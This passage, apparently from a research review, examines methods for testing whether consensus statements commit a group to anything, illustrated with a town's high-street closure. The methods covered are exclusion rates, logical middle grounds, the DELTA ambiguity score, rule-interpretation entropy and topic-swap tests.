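The same idea gives a quick test, the negation check, that needs no list. A statement passes if any informed person would assert its opposite. Statement A fails because nobody would argue for an unsafe and unpleasant high street. Statement B passes because Dev would say that the street should never be closed to cars. The word "informed" excludes people who object only because they have misunderstood the statement.

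The check works best on one claim at a time. Anyone who dislikes green could oppose "The high street should be safe and pleasant for everyone, with dark green benches", but the part about safety is still a platitude. The claim about benches also passes on its own, so the check detects platitudes but not irrelevant detail. It also gives only a yes or no answer, so B and D get the same result although D excludes eight more policies.

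Choosing the opposite also takes care. A resident might say that the street cannot be pleasant for everyone and that drivers should put up with some inconvenience for pedestrians' sake. This is a serious view, and it contradicts the words "for everyone" at the end of A. If the group meant those words as a promise to drivers, A commits it to more than the ten policies show. More likely nobody thought about them, so it would be worth asking the group before giving A any credit for them.

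### What logic adds about middle grounds

*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) builds a similar requirement into a formal definition of what people with conflicting views can agree on. It uses a finite language of statements and a set of models, each of which either satisfies a given statement or doesn't. For the high street, the ten policies can serve as the models. A set of statements is consistent if at least one model satisfies every statement in it, falsifiable if at least one model does not, and non-trivial if it is both consistent and falsifiable. Statement A is not falsifiable, because all ten policies satisfy it, and a draft with promises both to close the street and to keep it open is not consistent. Non-trivial statements on the town's list are therefore those with an exclusion rate above 0 and below 1.

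A middle ground is a set of statements that meets five postulates:

- P1: It is non-trivial.
- P2: If all the participants' statements are consistent together, it is equivalent to their combination.
- P3: Each statement in it is consistent with every single statement that any participant made.
- P4: Each statement in it follows from what at least one participant said.
- P5: No logically stronger set of statements meets P1 to P4.

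When participants conflict, finding a middle ground means weakening what they said. George and Ozaki borrow an example from the Moral Machine Experiment, which asked people whom to save in a car accident. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another prefers the reverse. If we leave out the dogs and soften "better" to "at least as good", we get a statement consistent with both views: saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children.

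George and Ozaki prove that if a statement meets both P3 and P4, so does every statement it entails, so weakening it further can't violate either one. Only P1 and P5 limit weakening. P1 rules out empty statements, and P5 requires the strongest set available. A drafter who checks only whether anybody objects is applying something like P3 alone, and has no reason to stop weakening the statement.

P1 alone doesn't guarantee much. George and Ozaki examine people who compare options on the most important feature first and use the next feature only to break a tie. For such people, a middle ground exists exactly when at least one of a short list of very weak statements meets P3 and P4. If the features are safety, trade and quiet, the list has six statements. One is "An option that is better for safety and trade is at least as good as one that is better only for quiet", which rules out only the view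 that quiet matters most. It can therefore be easy to show that a group has some common ground, even if that common ground contains very little.

P3 also has a gap, because it applies to each statement separately. If any combination of the town's policies can be put into a sentence, both of these sentences meet P3 and P4:

- "The street should be open, or closed in the daytime on weekdays with deliveries exempt, or closed at weekends with either nobody exempt or residents and disabled drivers exempt."
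- "The street should be open, or closed in the daytime on weekdays with deliveries exempt, or closed at weekends with deliveries exempt, or closed all week with nobody exempt."

Each sentence permits at least one policy that each resident accepts, but together the sentences permit only two policies, the open street and Eli's closure, and Ben and Chloe accept neither. Under the five postulates, this pair is the town's only middle ground. Dev and Eli each accept a single policy, so P3 requires every sentence to permit both of those policies. Ben and Chloe each accept more than one, so different sentences can permit different policies that they accept, and the sentences together can exclude all of them. The statement excludes eight of the ten policies, so it would score well as a commitment, but few people would call it a consensus.

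George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may conflict with a participant's statements taken together, and they leave a stronger version of P3 as an open question. They also prove that the same people can have several middle grounds that contradict one another, or none. The exclusion test should therefore compare the whole statement with whole positions, since both of the sentences above would have passed a sentence-by-sentence check.

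### People disagree about what follows

The calculations so far assume that one text either contradicts another or doesn't. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people see it that way. They showed sentence pairs from five datasets to 50 people each, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After they removed unreliable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If people disagreed only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should spread around one value. For most pairs they did, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, which suggests that two groups of readers had understood the pair differently.

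Raters disagreed more when the premise was a full paragraph instead of a single sentence, with the variance of their ratings rising from 0.41 to 0.56. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary because longer texts also take more effort to judge. Still, adding a page of background to a town's statement may not settle what the statement rules out.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) looked for the causes of such disagreement in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. In one of their examples, a speaker complains that a venue, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed in. Three of five annotators said it follows that the venue "doesn't hold many people", and the other two saw a contradiction. A statement about the high street that said "The closure should not affect many drivers" would cause the same kind of disagreement.

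Jiang and de Marneffe took most of the pairs they studied from a collection with 100 labels per pair, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). In their first round of analysis, about 29% of the disagreements they could explain came purely from inferences that were likely but not certain, and another 17% from the meaning of particular words. They chose pairs on which earlier annotators were divided, so these figures describe the causes of disagreement, not how common it is.

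One of the smaller causes was that people tended to see entailment when two texts shared much of their wording, even if one didn't strictly follow from the other. This is a particular worry for consensus statements, because a model that writes for a group will often borrow the members' own phrases, and a rater could mistake the shared wording for agreement.

Some disagreements between raters are avoidable. In nearly half of the 1,000 pairs checked for *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), it was unclear whether the two texts referred to the same thing. A town can tell its raters that the statement and the position concern the same street and the same decision. For ambiguous wording, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out the possible readings, then testing each one. "Closed at weekends or all week without exemptions" would then get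 a separate exclusion rate for each reading.

Readers also draw conclusions that a text doesn't strictly support. If C lost its last word and read "closed to cars at weekends", an all-week closure would still satisfy it, since a street closed all week is also closed at weekends. Read strictly, the shorter sentence excludes four policies, but many readers would take it to mean weekends only, which excludes seven. It makes sense to report both numbers, because seven is closer to what the residents think they have agreed to, but only four policies would still be excluded if somebody later insisted on the exact words.

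Software trained on the standard datasets is poor at detecting such implications. Havaldar and colleagues trained a language model, T5-XXL, on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on new examples. It recognised 91% to 98% of the entailments that followed directly from the wording, but only 50% to 71% of those that a reader had to work out. The newer models that researchers would use today may well do better.

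### How reliably can models find contradictions?

Direct evidence on pairs of opinions is scarce, and the closest recent work is Brackin's on privacy policies. An inference model first flagged pairs of statements that seemed to conflict, and a panel of three large language models then voted on the flagged pairs that were similar enough in meaning. The panel confirmed only 32 of 293 pairs from policies collected in 2026, and 79 of 663 from policies collected in 2015. Agreement among the three models was only moderate, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.57. No privacy experts have checked the verdicts, so it is unclear which of the two automatic methods is right when they disagree.

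A town would probably see a smaller share of false alarms, because contradictions should be rare within one company's policy, whereas Dev does disagree with everybody else. Missed contradictions could be a bigger problem. When Brackin repeated the analysis with other models and dropped the requirement that the two statements be similar, the share of 2026 policies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13% to 20%. Opponents often use different vocabulary, one talking about trade and the other about air quality, so a similarity filter could remove real contradictions. Five residents and four drafts make only 20 pairs, so no filter is needed.

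Brackin also told the panel's models not to count a practice as contradicting a promise if the promise's own hedging allowed for it. By the same rule, a hedged sentence about what the council "may wish" to do contradicts no one's position, although Dev would probably still vote against it.

A simpler check is whether a statement takes the same side as the majority. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that, according to a trained classifier, 56% of the Habermas Machine's statements did not match the majority position on the question. The figure for three general-purpose models was between 56% and 63%. A statement might fail to match because it takes the minority's side, because it takes no side, or because the classifier misread it, so these figures don't show that the statements opposed the majority. Comparing each statement with both positions, and keeping the neutral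 label, would help to separate these cases.

Asking several models, or one model several times, does not replace asking people. Ten identical verdicts from a model would not show that the town's residents agree on what the statement rules out. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), a study of inference between mathematical sentences, found that models spread their answers over fewer labels than people did. It also cites earlier work by Madaan and colleagues, who found that models' answers still differ more from people's answers than two groups of people differ from each other.

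## Do people agree on what the statement requires in a concrete case?

The exclusion test compares one general position with another. A traffic warden, however, has to apply the town's statement to a particular vehicle on a particular morning, and two wardens could read the same statement and decide differently. Researchers can check for this problem with a decision-derivation test. They give readers the statement and a short description of a case, then ask what the statement requires. The answers show whether each reader can reach a decision and whether they all reach the same one.

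Readers have to judge what the statement requires, not what they would like to happen. Dev opposes every closure, but he can still judge whether statement D ("closed to cars at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers") allows a particular driver in. If his answer matches Ana's, D settles that case even for people who disagree about the policy. Dong and colleagues ran such a test with human participants and told them to apply each text "like a referee applying the rules of a game".

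### How DELTA turns answers into a score

DELTA is a decision-derivation test with a formula attached. It needs several texts to compare, a set of cases and a group of raters. For each text and case, every rater answers two yes-or-no questions:

- Does the text permit the case? The answer q is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- Does the text prohibit the case? The answer q′ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

One might expect the two answers always to be opposites, but they often aren't when the text has little to do with the case. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but a rater may hesitate to say that it permits it. DELTA therefore combines the two answers into one judgment:

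x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

This gives 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 for "neither". Answering yes to both questions also gives 0.5, so the score doesn't distinguish a text that seems contradictory from one that seems not to address the case.

The next step is to average x over all the raters, which gives x̄. Dong and colleagues interpret x as the probability that a rater would decide in favour of the case, so "neither" counts as a coin flip. Two verdicts drawn independently from the group then conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This can't exceed 1/2, so doubling it gives a case score between 0 and 1:

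d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The case score is the sum of two parts. With ℓ raters, where x_k is the judgment of rater k and s² is the variance of the judgments, they are:

indecision within raters = (4/ℓ) × the sum of x_k(1 − x_k)

disagreement between raters = 4s²

The indecision term is the share of raters who answered "neither" or "both", because each of those answers is scored 0.5 and adds 1/ℓ to the term, while a definite answer adds nothing.

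Suppose five raters apply statement D to three cases:

| Case, on a Saturday | Answers | x̄ | Within raters | Between raters | Case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who lives elsewhere in the town drives down the high street | 3 permitted, 2 prohibited | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A café puts tables on the road | 5 neither | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone who lives on the high street drives home | 5 permitted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

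The DELTA score of a text is the average of its case scores, so D gets 0.65.

Different answers can produce the same total. If two raters had said "permitted", two "neither" and one "prohibited" about the driver from elsewhere in the town, the case score would still be 0.96, but 0.4 of it would come from indecision and 0.56 from disagreement. Reporting the two parts separately is useful because they may need different remedies. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang, who found that extra context reduced people's own uncertainty and that deliberation reduced disagreement between them. Using a single remedy for everything tended to improve one problem at the expense of the other. The town's residents need to discuss who counts as a resident. For the café tables, they could add a sentence or decide that a statement about cars doesn't need to cover them.

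The score also depends on which cases are chosen. Without the tables, D's score falls from 0.65 to 0.48, although its wording is unchanged. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that DELTA scores are comparable only between texts that the same raters have applied to the same cases.

### Clear statements that rule out nothing

Suppose the group adopts the statement "The council may do whatever it likes with the high street." All five raters would agree that this permits a weekend closure, an all-week closure and an open street. Every case would score 0, and so would the statement, making it less ambiguous than D by this measure even though it excludes none of the town's ten policies.

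The formula works as intended here, because it measures agreement and the raters agree. But the same thing happens with serious drafts. If the cases are the ten policies, raters should easily agree on how to apply B ("closed to cars at some times"), C ("closed at weekends only") and D, so all three would score about 0 on DELTA despite their very different exclusion rates.

The score for Statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") is harder to predict because the statement doesn't mention cars. If raters assume that a text permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, all ten cases score 0. If they answer "neither", all ten score 1. Some raters might even argue that only a closure makes the street safe, while others argue that a closure makes it unpleasant for drivers, and their disagreement would make the score high. A statement with an exclusion rate of 0 can therefore get almost any DELTA score.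 The sentence about dark green benches has the same problem. Raters need an instruction for cases the text doesn't address, and the researcher should report that instruction with the score.

DELTA therefore needs to be paired with a measure of exclusion, which the researcher can compute from the same answers. The second question is whether the text prohibits the case, so the measure is the share of cases that most raters consider prohibited. For the ten policies, this should give the same exclusion rates as before, except that readers now make the judgments. A statement with a low DELTA score and a high share of prohibited cases is both clear and committed. If both numbers are low, readers agree that the statement rules out almost nothing.

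This count depends on whose actions the cases describe. One of the university policies in the experiment by Dong and colleagues permits harsh criticism of public figures. It prohibits nothing that students and professors say, but it would rule out administrators disciplining a professor for insulting a senator. The town should therefore include cases about the council as well as drivers. Otherwise a statement that protects residents' access would seem to exclude nothing.

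### Can simulated readers replace real ones?

If 30 raters each answer two questions about 60 cases, a single text requires 3,600 answers. Dong and colleagues therefore built a version that uses language models for every step.

GPT-5 writes the cases. It receives two of the texts and must invent three scenarios that comply with one and violate the other. Given B and C, for example, it might invent an all-week closure, which B permits and C prohibits. This concentrates the cases on the points where the texts differ. But the cases come from the texts under test, so adding a new draft could change every draft's score. The town should therefore collect its cases, like its list of policies, before anyone writes a draft.

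GPT-5 also invents 30 stakeholders, in pairs with opposing interests, and writes four sentences of background for each. For a question about prisons that groups in the UK had discussed, one stakeholder was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan whose car had been stolen from her driveway. The prompts hadn't mentioned a country. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers the two questions as each stakeholder would. Dong and colleagues turned off its reasoning mode because reasoning tends to make the simulated raters agree. This setting can therefore change how much disagreement is measured, which is another reason not to read a single DELTA score as an absolute amount of ambiguity.

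To compare this version with human judgments, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies. The vaguest included "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and one of the clearest followed the US legal test for incitement. They also paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases, such as an invitation to Condoleezza Rice to speak on civil rights. Each of 300 participants in the US applied two policies to all 20 cases. This gave every policy 30 raters, split evenly between Republicans, Independents and Democrats. The researchers replaced the 7% of respondents who failed an attention check.

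The moderate correlation of 0.48 between the simulated and human scores comes from this experiment. It is imprecise because it is based on only 20 policies. If we treat the policies as a random sample, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.75. The intervals that Dong and colleagues calculated account for which people happened to take part, but not for possible variation in the models' output.

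The instructions may explain some of the gap between simulated and real raters. The human participants were told to set aside their feelings about the speech and the policy, but the prompt for the simulated raters told them to think carefully "from their own point of view". A simulated student activist who found a remark offensive could therefore let that affect the verdict. Each simulated rater also judged all 20 policies, while each human participant judged two.

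Either instruction could be right for a consensus statement, depending on the purpose. Asking people to act as referees shows whether the wording settles a case for readers who are trying to be fair. Asking them to answer as interested parties is closer to what will happen at the barrier, where the plumber will have a reason to read the statement generously because he needs to get to a job.

Simulated DELTA, which has a model go through the cases one by one, did better than both the word list described earlier and LLM judges. The judges' direct ratings of ambiguity, averaged over three models, were only weakly related to the human scores. The researchers also tried a prompt that explained the idea behind DELTA and told the judge to imagine three or four borderline scenarios before rating. One of its examples was a rule that all new commercial developments must achieve net-zero emissions from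 the date of completion. People could reasonably disagree about whether this precise-sounding rule lets a developer buy carbon offsets. Even with this prompt, the judges' ratings were a poor guide to how much people disagreed.

A smaller test might be enough to rank a few drafts. When Dong and colleagues recalculated the simulated scores for the speech policies with random sets of 10 cases and 10 raters, the rankings correlated on average at 0.87 with the ranking from all 20 cases and 30 raters. But each smaller set was part of the full one, so some of this agreement is automatic. The result shows that the ranking is stable within one collection of cases and raters, although a new collection might produce a different ranking.

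Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their human check covers one subject in one country, and that political affiliation was the only difference in viewpoint they deliberately balanced. They also used simulated DELTA on statements from public consultations and from the Habermas Machine, without human scores to compare the results with.

### Precise wording that divides readers

DELTA's clearest success is on the misleading texts mentioned earlier. To see how such texts work, consider two statements about the high street:

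- "On Saturdays the street should belong to people on foot."
- "From 10:00 to 16:00 on Saturdays, the street should be closed to all non-essential vehicles."

Traders and parents might well agree on what the sentence about people on foot rules out, even though it sounds like a slogan. They might disagree on how to apply the sentence about non-essential vehicles, which contains exact times and sounds like a regulation. Traders might count a bakery van as essential and a school minibus as non-essential, while parents think the opposite.

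Dong and colleagues based their texts about Australia's head of state on the country's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. They started with two texts, two groups of readers and four cases. One text sounded vague but should lead both groups to the same verdict on every case, while the other sounded concrete but should divide them on every case. They then expanded the set to 20 texts, ten of each type, with 32 cases and 30 simulated raters. DELTA ranked the ten texts designed for agreement as the ten least ambiguous. Both kinds of LLM judge got the order almost completely wrong, including the one told to think about disagreement.

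The comparison was unequal, though, because DELTA's input included descriptions of how each simulated rater interprets the disputed terms. The judges saw only the text and the question under discussion, without any cases or descriptions of readers, so they could not know which terms the two groups would understand differently. A fairer test would give the judges the same descriptions and cases. It would also help to have real people apply the texts, because the researchers designed the expected disagreements themselves.

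The result does suggest that whether "essential" is clear depends on who will have to apply it, so a town that tests its statement only on traders could miss the argument about the minibus.

Dong and colleagues don't claim that DELTA would work on texts designed to mislead it. It would be easy to start a set of such texts by pairing statements that permit everything with detailed statements that leave a few hard cases open. DELTA would rate the ones that permit everything higher.

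### Readers who follow different rules of interpretation

People can also disagree because they interpret the same statement differently. Under statement C, a narrow reader might let the plumber's van through on a Saturday because a van isn't a car. A broad reader might turn it away because C is meant to keep traffic out. Both understand the word "car", but they disagree about whether the wording or the purpose should decide. Lawyers call these two approaches textualism and purposivism, and have long argued over them.

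He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure how much such differences matter for the written rules that AI companies use to train models. A version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Each "reasonable interpreter" in the study decides whether a chatbot's response complies with a rule. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who give the verdict y, the ambiguity of the rule in scenario s is the entropy of their verdicts:

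D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

For yes-or-no verdicts, this measure is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when they split evenly. It behaves much like DELTA's case score. A 3–2 split gives 0.97 here and 0.96 in DELTA, and a 4–1 split gives 0.72 here and 0.64 in DELTA. The main difference is that He and colleagues don't let their interpreters answer "neither", so when a rule has nothing to do with a response, each interpreter has to decide whether that counts as compliance.

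He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, and used five open-source language models to interpret them in scenarios taken from real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models' verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the scenarios. One differing verdict was enough to break unanimity, so the models were not necessarily evenly split. For the rule that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, the verdicts were not unanimous in more than 85% of scenarios.

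The same equality rule was among the most stable when He and colleagues instead gave one model 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. Even with the strategies chosen to produce the most disagreement, the entropy was only 0.029 for the equality rule, compared with 0.536 for a rule about minimising existential risks. A plausible explanation is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. Different models may handle an irrelevant rule differently, while one model handles it the same way whatever strategy it follows. Whatever the cause, a rule can look very ambiguous or hardly ambiguous at all, depending on who counts as a reasonable reader. A town should choose its raters from the people who will live with the statement, before seeing any scores.

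### Reducing the disagreement

He and colleagues tried two ways to make readers agree more. The first was to leave the text unchanged and tell every reader how to interpret it. They chose the five rules with the highest entropy among the five models and had all the models follow the same strategy, trying each of the 12 strategies in turn. Across the five rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow, but no single strategy worked for every rule. Nearly all of them helped with a rule about minimising assumptions about the user. Only one produced a net improvement for a rule that a response must show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", because the others created more disagreement in scenarios where the models had previously agreed than they removed elsewhere.

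A group could do the same by adding "Read this statement according to its purpose" to C. This would probably keep the plumber's van out, but it would also change what the group has agreed to, so the members should see the instruction before they endorse the statement.

The alternative is to rewrite the text. For another five rules, He and colleagues had a small language model propose revisions and kept those that reduced disagreement between the 12 strategies. One method generated ten candidates at a time and selected the best. Another trained the model through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for changing too much of the original wording. On 5,000 new scenarios, the best revisions that kept close to the original meaning reduced average entropy considerably:

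| The response must … | Entropy before | The revised response must … | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and other cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and related rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
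| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

For each revision in the table, most of the seven people who compared it with the original rule saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revised rule about torture requires less than the original. If a chatbot gives someone a pancake recipe, a strict reader could say that it breaks the original rule because it doesn't discourage torture, while every reader can agree that it follows the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the fall in entropy could therefore come from almost every response satisfying the revised rule, rather than from the rule being more precise. Counting how many responses the interpreters rejected before and after each revision would help to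 distinguish these explanations.

The same thing could happen with a statement about the high street. Readers might disagree about whether new parking spaces fit "The council should discourage driving on the high street", and even more about whether new benches do. If the statement were "The council should not promote driving on the high street", they would probably agree about most decisions, but only because most decisions don't promote driving.

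The method that generated ten candidates at a time replaced the rule about long-term risks for humanity with a requirement that every response include at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safety. This is a strange substitute, but it makes agreement easier because anyone can check whether a response contains a rhyme. The annotators' verdicts on this method were poor overall, and He and colleagues conclude that a person needs to review the rules at the end. They also note that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule expresses what its makers intended, and that people sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule open.

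### When the parts of a statement conflict

All these tests become harder when a statement contains several principles, such as "The high street should be safe for children and convenient for shoppers." Two readers might agree completely on what is safe and what is convenient, and still disagree about a Saturday closure that makes shopping harder, because one puts safety first and the other weighs the two equally. More precise definitions of "safe" and "convenient" won't resolve this disagreement, because the statement doesn't rank the two principles.

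*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this can make. A language model took records of people choosing the better of two chatbot responses and wrote a "constitution", a list of principles meant to explain their choices. The researchers then used the list to predict further choices. They used different procedures, which they call executors, to turn the principles into a decision. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and picked a response. Another applied each principle separately and took a majority vote.

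Given the same principles, these two executors chose the same response only 73.4% of the time, averaged over 18 combinations of dataset and model. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 78.4% after Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote others using examples where those principles had succeeded or failed.

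Neither figure measures agreement between human readers. The executors differed mainly in how they combined the principles, and a model that reads the whole list can also fill gaps with its own preferences. For a consensus statement, this suggests testing cases in which the principles conflict, as well as cases that test one word at a time. If readers agree about each principle but disagree about the cases in which they conflict, the group needs to decide which principle takes priority.

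Clifford and colleagues also compared different models on single principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% to 73% of the time. But when the same model judged the same principles again, it gave the same judgement only 80.5% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between readers may therefore come from individual readers being inconsistent.

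This matters for simulated DELTA, which asks each question only once and uses a setting that makes the model's answers vary. A simulated trader who says "permitted" might have said "prohibited" on another attempt. DELTA's indecision term includes this chance variation only if the answers to the two questions happen to conflict. Otherwise, the variation is counted as disagreement between raters. Repeating some of the questions would show how large this effect is, and would be useful with people too. If a resident lets the bakery van through on Monday and turns it away on Thursday, a conflict between that resident and a neighbour is weak evidence that they understand the statement differently.

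## Would the same statement fit another topic or another group?

All the tests so far tell the reader which question the group discussed. Hiding the question helps check how much of the statement is about it. In a topic swap, the reader sees a statement with its topic words masked and has to say which of several questions it answers. In a group swap, the reader knows the question, sees what several groups think about it, and has to match the statement to the right group. Both tests measure how generic a statement is, meaning how well it would fit another question or group.

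People can rate a text highly even when it is generic. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed this in a classroom experiment published in 1949. He gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a character sketch supposedly based on their answers. Every student got the same sketch, which Forer had put together mostly from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy about 4.3 on average. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

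The students weren't exactly wrong, since nearly everyone is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, but they couldn't tell from their own copy that the sketch described their neighbours just as well. Similarly, members of a group who rate only their own statement can't tell whether it would suit another group equally well. The comparison is limited, because a personality sketch is supposed to set one person apart, while a consensus statement may properly suit people outside the group.

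### Hiding the topic

The simplest topic swap replaces a statement's subject with another. If the town's statement A were about the public library, it would read "The public library should be safe and pleasant for everyone", which makes as much sense as the original. The same change makes statement D nonsensical, because it would describe a library that is closed to cars at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers.

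To get a score, a researcher needs an equal number of statements on each of several questions and a rule for masking them. One possible rule blanks out every word that appears in the question, plus any word that occurs mainly in statements on that question. A reader then sees one masked statement with a list of eight questions in random order and must pick the question it answers, even if unsure. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Readers shouldn't see exactly one statement per question, because they could then find some answers by elimination.

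It is hard to decide how much to mask. If only "high street" is masked, readers can still identify the topic of both B and D from the word "cars", although B excludes just one policy. If "cars", "closed", "residents" and "drivers" are masked too, D loses much of what it commits the town to. It makes sense to run the test with light and heavy masking and report both results. Readers should also see some unmasked statements. If they can't identify the topics of those, the questions overlap too much or the readers aren't paying attention.

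Using language models as readers is cheap, but they may detect faint clues that people miss, and they may have seen published statements in their training data. Human readers are the better choice if the aim is to find out what a citizen could learn from the text.

### From accuracy to information

An accuracy of 50% is impressive with eight questions and worthless with two. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, puts such figures on a common scale by converting accuracy into a minimum number of bits. With M equally likely questions and an error rate e:

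information ≥ log₂ M − H₂(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)

where H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the formula by considering what someone would still need to find out after hearing the reader's guess. Before the guess, eight equally likely questions amount to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. After it, learning whether the guess was right resolves at most H₂(e) bits. If the guess was wrong, which happens in a fraction e of cases, the seven remaining questions leave at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The rest of the original 3 bits must have come from the text.

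At 50% accuracy, this gives 3 − 1 − 1.40, or about 0.6 bits. At 90% it gives 3 − 0.47 − 0.28, or about 2.25 bits. The minimum also depends on how many questions the reader had to choose from:

| Accuracy | 2 questions | 4 questions | 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.79 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.37 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |

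Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler formula, (1 − e) × log₂ M − 1, which is fine for long lists but too loose for eight questions. It gives only 0.5 and 1.7 bits for the same two accuracies.

These figures are minimums because a guess based only on the text cannot contain more information about the question than the text does, and a better reader might extract more. Suppose a reader always narrows the eight questions down to the right pair, say the minimum wage and the retirement age, and then picks one at random. Accuracy is 50%, so the formula gives a minimum of only 0.6 bits because it ignores the pattern of errors, but narrowing eight questions to two provides 2 bits. Researchers should therefore publish which questions readers confused with which, as well as the overall accuracy.

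These bits measure how much a statement reveals about which question the group discussed, whereas statements A to D got their bits for excluding policies. A council that already knows the question learns nothing from this information. "The wage should be fair", the Agora rubric's example of an empty statement, would get the full 3 bits if the word "wage" were left unmasked, even though it rules out no wage that anybody defends. Masking reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because "Everyone who works full time deserves a decent living" points to the same question without using the word.

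A low score can also mislead. "The current arrangement should stay exactly as it is" would fit any of the eight questions, so no reader could tell which one it answers. But in the high street question, where cars can currently drive at all times, it excludes nine of the ten policies. The topic swap helps find texts that deserve a closer look, but a researcher needs the exclusion rate to decide whether they are empty.

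### Replies that fit any message

Engineers encountered generic text in early chatbots. For *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a neural network on film subtitles and asked it "what is your name?" Its top-ranked reply was "I don't know", well ahead of "My name is Robert". The same reply ranked first for "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?" The network ranked replies by their probability given the message, which favored common phrases that suit any message.

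Their remedy was to score each reply in both directions:

score = (1 − λ) × log p(reply | message) + λ × log p(message | reply)

The second term is in effect a topic swap. It is high when a model that sees only the reply would find the original message likely, and λ sets its weight. On Twitter conversations, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words rose from 0.107 to 0.270.

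That ratio measures variety of wording, not variety of meaning. Li and colleagues also tried adding an older technique for making outputs differ, and got variations such as "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know". A drafting system that found 70 ways to call for a safe and pleasant street would also score as varied. Current language models are far more capable than these networks, so the experiment doesn't show that current models write generic statements.

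### Matching a statement to its group

Suppose three more groups in the town discuss the high street. A reader sees the opinions of all four groups and one statement, and has to say which group the statement represents. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If all four groups received statement A, no reader could do better than guessing. Statement D would be easier to match to its group if only one group talked about letting residents and disabled drivers through.

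Several clues can make it too easy to match a statement to its group. Phrases borrowed from members can reveal their group, so it helps to paraphrase the statement before the test. Irrelevant details can also reveal it, as when a statement mentions dark green benches and only one group talked about benches. The statement's direction is a third clue. If two of the four groups favour a closure and two oppose it, a reader who gathers only that the statement favours the closure can guess the right group half the time. To find out whether a statement conveys more than a direction, the researcher should compare groups that lean the same way.

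Groups that agree should get similar statements, so a low score isn't always a fault. Even groups with different opinions may agree on a particular policy, and the same sentence would then be right for both. One way to check is to have a person also write a statement for each group. If readers can match the person's statements to the groups but not the model's, the model has probably left out something that distinguished the groups.

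The closest published precedent measured agreement with statements and had no matching task. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) worried that their model might have learned to write statements that appeal to people in general. For some statements, the model used the opinions of only three or four members of a five-person group, but all five rated the result. Members whose opinions the model hadn't seen agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). They also rated the statements' quality 0.10 points lower, but that difference could be chance.

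So the opinions did affect what the model wrote, and in a way that members noticed. Most of the group's opinions stayed in, so exchanging whole groups might well produce a larger gap. But we can't tell from this result what changed in the statements. A statement that only switched from yes to no as the majority shifted could produce such a gap, and so could one that mentioned the worries of some members and not of others. The gap is also an average, so some statements could have been entirely generic.

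More recently, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) tested common-ground statements that a GPT model wrote on six US political topics. One version of the model received only the topic, with no information about the group. Another received the topic and 20 opinion statements on it. GPT-5 mini simulated 100 voters with different personal backgrounds, who ranked 100 existing statements, and the researchers worked out where each new statement would fall in the rankings.

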